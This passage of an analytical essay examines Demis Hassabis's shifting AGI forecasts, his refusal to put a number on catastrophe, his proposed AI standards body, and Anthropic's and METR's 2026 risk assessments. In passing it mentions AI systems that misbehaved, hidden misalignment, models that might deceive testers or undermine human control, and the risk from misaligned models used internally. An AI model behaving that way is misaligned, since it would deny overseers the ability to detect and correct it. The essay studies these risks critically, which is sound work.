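But the British Museum lecture contradicts "not really". If Hassabis believed what he said there, his forecast moved from 2030 to at least 2045 and back again. If he did not, his public statements from that period don't reliably reflect his private view, so nobody can use them to confirm that it stayed the same.

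He has also described having doubts in DeepMind's first years. Speaking at Stanford, he recalled the months when its program for Atari games could not win a single point at Pong and the company was running out of money. He wondered whether they were 10 or even 20 years too early. The doubt passed after the program won a point, and then whole games. His estimate has not always been 2030, though it may have returned to that year.

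Much of the apparent movement since 2023 is due to time passing. Someone who always expects AGI in 2030 will say 20 years in 2010, seven in 2023, five in 2025 and less than four in October 2026, and headline writers can present each smaller number as an acceleration. Repeating "five years" every year actually moves the date a year later each time. Hassabis moved his date slightly later in this way when he told Stebbings "within the next 5 years", a period that ends nine months after the one he gave Fridman. But he also called it "a very good chance", which may mean more than 50%, so it is unclear whether he had become more or less optimistic.

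Staying "on track" for the same target year makes sense only if the yearly chance of AGI rises over the period. If the founders had given AGI an even chance within 20 years, with the same chance of about 3.4% each year, sixteen years without AGI would not have changed the odds for the next 20, and their even-chance date in 2026 would be 2046. The yearly chance would rise if AGI needs a certain amount of computing power and ideas and the field is approaching it on schedule. The founders did reason this way, which is a reason to model Hassabis's beliefs with a rising yearly chance rather than a constant one.

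"On track" is in some tension with his remark to Stebbings that AI was ahead of his expectations in most areas. He mentioned video models and Genie, a DeepMind system that generates interactive worlds. If the date is still the same, something else must be behind, presumably the abilities he still listed as missing. His definition of AGI requires every human cognitive ability, so the date depends on the slowest one to develop.

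The commercial race also complicates the claim. Hassabis said at Stanford that he would have preferred to build AGI in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that it might then have arrived ten years later. The success of transformers with language, which he called probably his only scientific surprise in 15 years, turned AI into a commercial product and attracted investment. So if AGI comes around 2030, the 2010 forecast will have been right partly because of a race whose trigger he did not foresee. He did fear a race at the time, and the founders may have allowed for one. If they did not, something else must have gone more slowly than they expected and offset the speed-up.

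### The change in October 2026

Hassabis told the interviewer, Ben Cohen, "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the *Wall Street Journal* interview. He had not made his standard for AGI easier to meet, as InternetUA reports that he still wanted consistent thinking and original ideas and still proposed the Einstein test.

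The *Journal* gave his earlier 2026 estimate as three to five years, according to Kanchwala, who also notes that other outlets cite longer ranges from Davos and from the February summit in India. Three to five years fairly reflects what he said at Stanford, since 2029 to 2031 was about that far away in May. The middle of the range fell from four years to two and a half over five months. The passage of time accounts for nearly half a year of that drop, and the remaining year or so was a real change in his forecast. That change is smaller than the unexplained jump of early 2025, but this time he said he was updating.

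A comparison with July 2025 needs probabilities, and he gave none in October. The simplest assumption is that two and a half years, the middle of the range, is now his even-chance date. From late October 2026 to 23 July 2030 is about 3.75 years. At a constant yearly chance, the July 2025 forecast with no further news would have fallen to

1 − 0.5^(3.75/5) ≈ 41%,

because 15 months had passed without AGI. An even-chance date two and a half years away gives

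1 − 0.5^(3.75/2.5) ≈ 65%.

The chance Hassabis gives to AGI by July 2030 rose from 50% to 65%, 24 points above the 41% it would otherwise have been. The chance for each year almost doubled, from 13% to 24%.

A probability of 41% is odds of about 0.68 to 1, and 65% is about 1.83 to 1, so the odds grew by a factor of 2.7. To justify that increase, Hassabis would need to have seen developments that were 2.7 times as likely if AGI is coming by July 2030 as if it is not. Fifteen months of fast progress could plausibly provide that much evidence.

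This result depends on the assumptions. If the yearly chance of AGI rises from 2% to 25% over the five years, 15 months without AGI lower the 50% forecast only to about 48%, because little of the chance fell in those months. By "two to three years", Hassabis may also mean more than a 50% chance within two and a half years. If he thinks AGI is 80% likely within three years, he must give it at least an 80% chance by July 2030. Those odds are about six times the odds at 41%, the figure for a constant yearly chance.

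None of the reports quotes a reason for the October change. 澎湃新闻 gives Isomorphic Labs as one basis for it, citing the $2.1 billion the company raised in May and its plan to start a first human trial by the end of 2026. The reporter's link is weak because Isomorphic builds on AlphaFold, which Hassabis described at Stanford as the kind of specialised system that people could use to cure diseases without waiting for AGI.

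He had given better reasons at Stanford in the spring, when he said that agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and the use of tools by AI had become "genuinely useful" that year, and that several things he had thought were further away had arrived together. He gave this as his reason for saying that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", using "singularity" to mean the new era that AGI would bring. He kept his 2030 date at the time, but more progress of the same kind over the summer could have changed it.

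The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 is an obvious possible reason for his earlier date, but it should not have surprised him much, because he had told Perrigo in spring 2025 that he was "pretty sure" AI systems would solve a Millennium Prize problem soon. At Davos he said that AI systems that improve themselves without a human in the loop could also speed up progress, though he did not know whether this would work. If he had seen signs of such self-improvement inside Google, they would be a much stronger reason for an earlier date than any theorem.

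Hassabis had also stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind in August, in a restructuring that followed delayed models and a string of senior departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). He therefore had less need in October to sell the lab's progress to customers and recruits. But he was still Alphabet's chief scientist and the head of a drug company that depends on faith in AI, so he was not a disinterested forecaster.

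## Why he puts no number on catastrophe

At 1:58:08 in the interview, Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom), an informal name for someone's estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe for humanity. Fridman called the question "ridiculous" and, without setting a time limit, defined p(doom) more broadly as the chance that human civilisation destroys itself.

Hassabis gave no number for the risk of catastrophe, saying that one would "imply a level of precision that is not there", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's transcript. He also said he didn't know how other people got their numbers. He described the risk only as "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible", which he found sobering enough.

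### The case for "cautious optimism"

He then explained how people should act without a number. He said nobody knows how capable AI will become, how fast it will take off or how controllable it will be. It might cure all diseases and end scarcity, or it might bring about the disasters that p(doom) refers to. He thinks doing without AI would be dangerous too, because people would struggle to deal with climate change, ageing and limited resources on their own. He concluded that the only rational approach is to "proceed with cautious optimism".

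That conclusion doesn't follow from the premises alone. Someone who accepts all of them could still want to slow down, because a delay only postpones AI's benefits, while a catastrophe would cancel them. Whether a delay is worth it depends partly on the size of the risk, which Hassabis won't put a number on.

A simple model shows how much depends on it. Suppose a good outcome brings equal benefits every year for 100 years, a catastrophe brings none, and waiting t years removes a fifth of the risk p. Going ahead now is worth 100(1 − p) on average, and waiting is worth (100 − t)(1 − 0.8p). The two are equal when

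t = 20p / (1 − 0.8p).

| Risk of catastrophe | Expected deaths if it killed 8 billion people | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1 week |
| 1% | 80 million | 10 weeks |
| 10% | 800 million | 2.2 years |
| 30% | 2.4 billion | 7.9 years |

The risk in every row is "non-zero", and most people would call even 0.1% non-negligible when the possible loss is this large. But the right policy differs greatly between rows. At 0.1%, it makes sense to keep building and fund more safety research, while at 30% governments would have good reason to halt the largest projects for years. The delays depend on the invented inputs, and assuming a longer period of benefits would lengthen all of them.

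Counting the other dangers Hassabis mentions shortens the longest worthwhile delay, but not by much unless those dangers are enormous. With a 10% risk from AI, that delay falls from 2.2 years to about 1.1 if each year of waiting adds a 1% chance that civilisation ends in some other disaster that AI would have prevented. Climate change and ageing do terrible harm, but neither seems likely to end civilisation. The model already includes the lives an earlier cure would have saved in the benefits lost each year.

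A better argument for proceeding is that if less careful rivals carry on, a delay by one laboratory may not remove a fifth of the risk, or any of it. This is a reason for laboratories to slow down together, and Hassabis has since accepted that this might be necessary. In his July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he repeats the case for cautious optimism. But he adds that people can deal with the technical risks only if they give themselves "the time and space", which they are not doing at present. He would let a new standards body coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

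Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their models' training to improve safety after a wave of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved.

Hassabis has said he would prefer a CERN-like route to AGI, even if it took perhaps ten years longer. This suggests that he doesn't think the risk is tiny, since ten years would be a long delay to accept for a risk of 0.1%. In the model above, a ten-year delay that removed all of the risk would be worthwhile only if the risk were over 10%, or over 1% if the benefits lasted 1,000 years. Neither figure can be taken as his p(doom), because he may have had other reasons to prefer that route, such as better science or more time for society to adapt.

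### Why a number for AGI and none for catastrophe?

The main objection to his refusal is that an hour earlier he had given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. That forecast is also deeply uncertain, and he qualified it with "sort of". He could have said "sort of 10%" about catastrophe without claiming any more precision than he had about AGI.

One possible reply is that AGI forecasters can extrapolate from trends, as DeepMind's founders did in 2010, while anyone forecasting catastrophe has no such trend and no past cases to count. A catastrophe forecast would also have to cover what happens after AGI arrives, which Hassabis called "uncharted territory" in the World Economic Forum's Davos transcript.

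This explains why a number for catastrophe would be less reliable, but it doesn't justify giving none. His AGI forecast also goes well beyond the trends, which don't show when any missing breakthroughs will come. His 50% forecast also provides part of the calculation. If c is the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe, given that it arrives by 2030, then the chance of both is 0.5c, which is 1% if c is 2% and 10% if c is 20%. The remaining uncertainty is in c and in the harm that people could do with AI systems short of AGI.

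He could also have given a range. By saying 1% to 20%, he would have acknowledged great uncertainty while still ruling out both near-certain doom and a risk as small as 0.1%. That range wouldn't settle much policy, though, because the longest worthwhile delay in the model would be anywhere from ten weeks to nearly five years. Reporters would probably also quote only the top figure. But "non-zero" and "probably non-negligible" already amount to a range, with a vague lower limit and no upper limit.

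His essay says the future "is not yet written", which could be another defence. If the risk depends on what people do next, a single figure could mislead them into treating it as fixed. This is a good reason to give two figures, perhaps one for the present race and one for a world with far more safety research. The difference would be an estimate of how much the extra research reduces the risk. He already forecasts the date of AGI, which also depends on people's choices, including how much Google spends on it.

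Other people in the industry do give numbers. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports one from September 2026. Lila Ibrahim, another senior executive at Google DeepMind, was as wary as Hassabis of giving an exact percentage, according to Fortune (2026). Executives have a commercial reason to be cautious, because a high figure would alarm customers and regulators and a low one would look complacent. An early date for AGI can help attract investors and recruits. These incentives fit Hassabis's choice to forecast AGI but put no number on catastrophe, though his concern about precision may be entirely sincere.

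### Misuse, loss of control and his remedies

Fridman asked Hassabis whether he worried more about people abusing AI or about AI itself. Hassabis said the two dangers "operate over different timescales" and are equally important.

The first danger is that individuals or rogue states use a general-purpose technology to do harm. He finds this especially awkward because he favours open science, and DeepMind gave AlphaFold to the scientific community. Anything that keeps a powerful system from bad actors tends to keep it from good ones too, and he had "not heard a clear solution" to that. The second danger is that systems become more autonomous as they approach AGI and stop obeying the limits people set.

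One of his ideas for the first danger is that AI could give early warning of someone preparing a biological or nuclear attack. That depends on solving the second danger, because the monitoring AI must be reliable. He called this an "interlocking problem".

By July 2026 he saw misuse as much more urgent. He called AI-driven cyberattacks "warning shots" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within 18 months, he said, open-source models beyond any government's control could have the same abilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall them, so testing needs to happen before release.

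His main remedy in the Fridman interview was research to define the risks more precisely and reduce them, and he thought there probably needed to be ten times as much. He didn't say whether he meant money, people or computing power, or how much of the increase should come from his own laboratory, where he had the authority to order it.

He also wanted at least the United States and China to agree on some basic standards. He hoped the world's best researchers would carefully complete the last steps to AGI together, in something like CERN, before anyone deployed it. He said this when asked about a new Manhattan Project, which he thought would be "very dangerous". A joint project would ease the race that puts any one laboratory at a disadvantage if it slows down. But it would require rival governments to share a technology that both see as a source of power, and Hassabis conceded that cooperation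 was difficult in the current political climate.

### From reassurance to a standards body

In 2015 he answered fears of dangerous AI by saying that such scenarios were many decades away. In January 2023 he told TIME, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." That May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His concern grew as his public dates for AGI came closer, which is consistent if he thinks the danger comes mainly with AGI, but it also means that his calm in 2015 was justified only if his forecast was right.

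McDowell reports that at Stanford in the spring of 2026, Hassabis worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and asked for "smart regulation" that could keep pace with the technology. In the July essay, he proposed that the United States set up a standards body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for most of it, and its board would include independent experts.

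Developers would at first volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception, and the body would update them perhaps every quarter. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. He told Axios that he hoped to see the body operating before the end of 2026.

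The plan addresses misuse better than loss of control. A laboratory can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, but the proposed tests would come only in the last 30 days before release. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges that misaligned models (ones with aims their developers didn't intend) are more likely to cause catastrophe through use inside the company than through outside use. If the same is true of other laboratories, tests just before release could come too late to address most of that risk.

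In October 2026 Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Kanchwala sees some tension between this remark and a report from a Dublin summit the week before, where Hassabis warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their safety standards. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reports that he called that month for a balance between regulating AI and seizing its opportunities.

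According to 澎湃新闻, his reason is that rules written before people understand a technology will almost certainly be wrong. This fits the July plan fairly well, because tests that change every quarter are easier to correct than a law and would become compulsory only after a trial.

But the best argument against waiting is also in the essay, where Hassabis wrote that advances in AI were outpacing people's understanding of it. If understanding has to come first and keeps falling behind, binding rules may not arrive before AGI, which by his October forecast is only two or three years away. Governments can repeal a bad rule but may not be able to undo a catastrophe. Hassabis doesn't seem to oppose regulation in general. On 1 December he backed the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, on AI regulation and governance, which he called very important, according to IT之家's *谷歌DeepMind哈萨比斯力挺英国首相，呼吁全球共管AI风险*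 (2026).

### Attempts to measure the risk since

Hassabis had told Fridman that research should define the risks more precisely. The most detailed public attempt since then is probably Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary.

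Anthropic states the likelihood of its main claims in words. It calls severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour "very unlikely", and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment exists. One reader might take "somewhat likely" to mean 80% and another 55%, so the second would put the chance that the safeguards fail at 45% rather than 20%, more than twice as high.

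Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

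The reason for the rating matters more for Hassabis's question than the rating itself. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as they improve unless safeguards improve too, so the low rating would be least reassuring about AGI.

In November METR reviewed another section of the report, on AI that speeds up AI research, this time with extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rates the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July as low. METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

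These reviews can't be used to estimate p(doom) because they cover only one company's existing models, and p(doom) would have to cover every developer and systems that don't exist yet. Cotra writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. That supports Hassabis's claim that the risk can't be estimated precisely. But Anthropic and METR have both committed to a rating of "low", which could later be shown to be wrong, and Hassabis could commit to at least that much.
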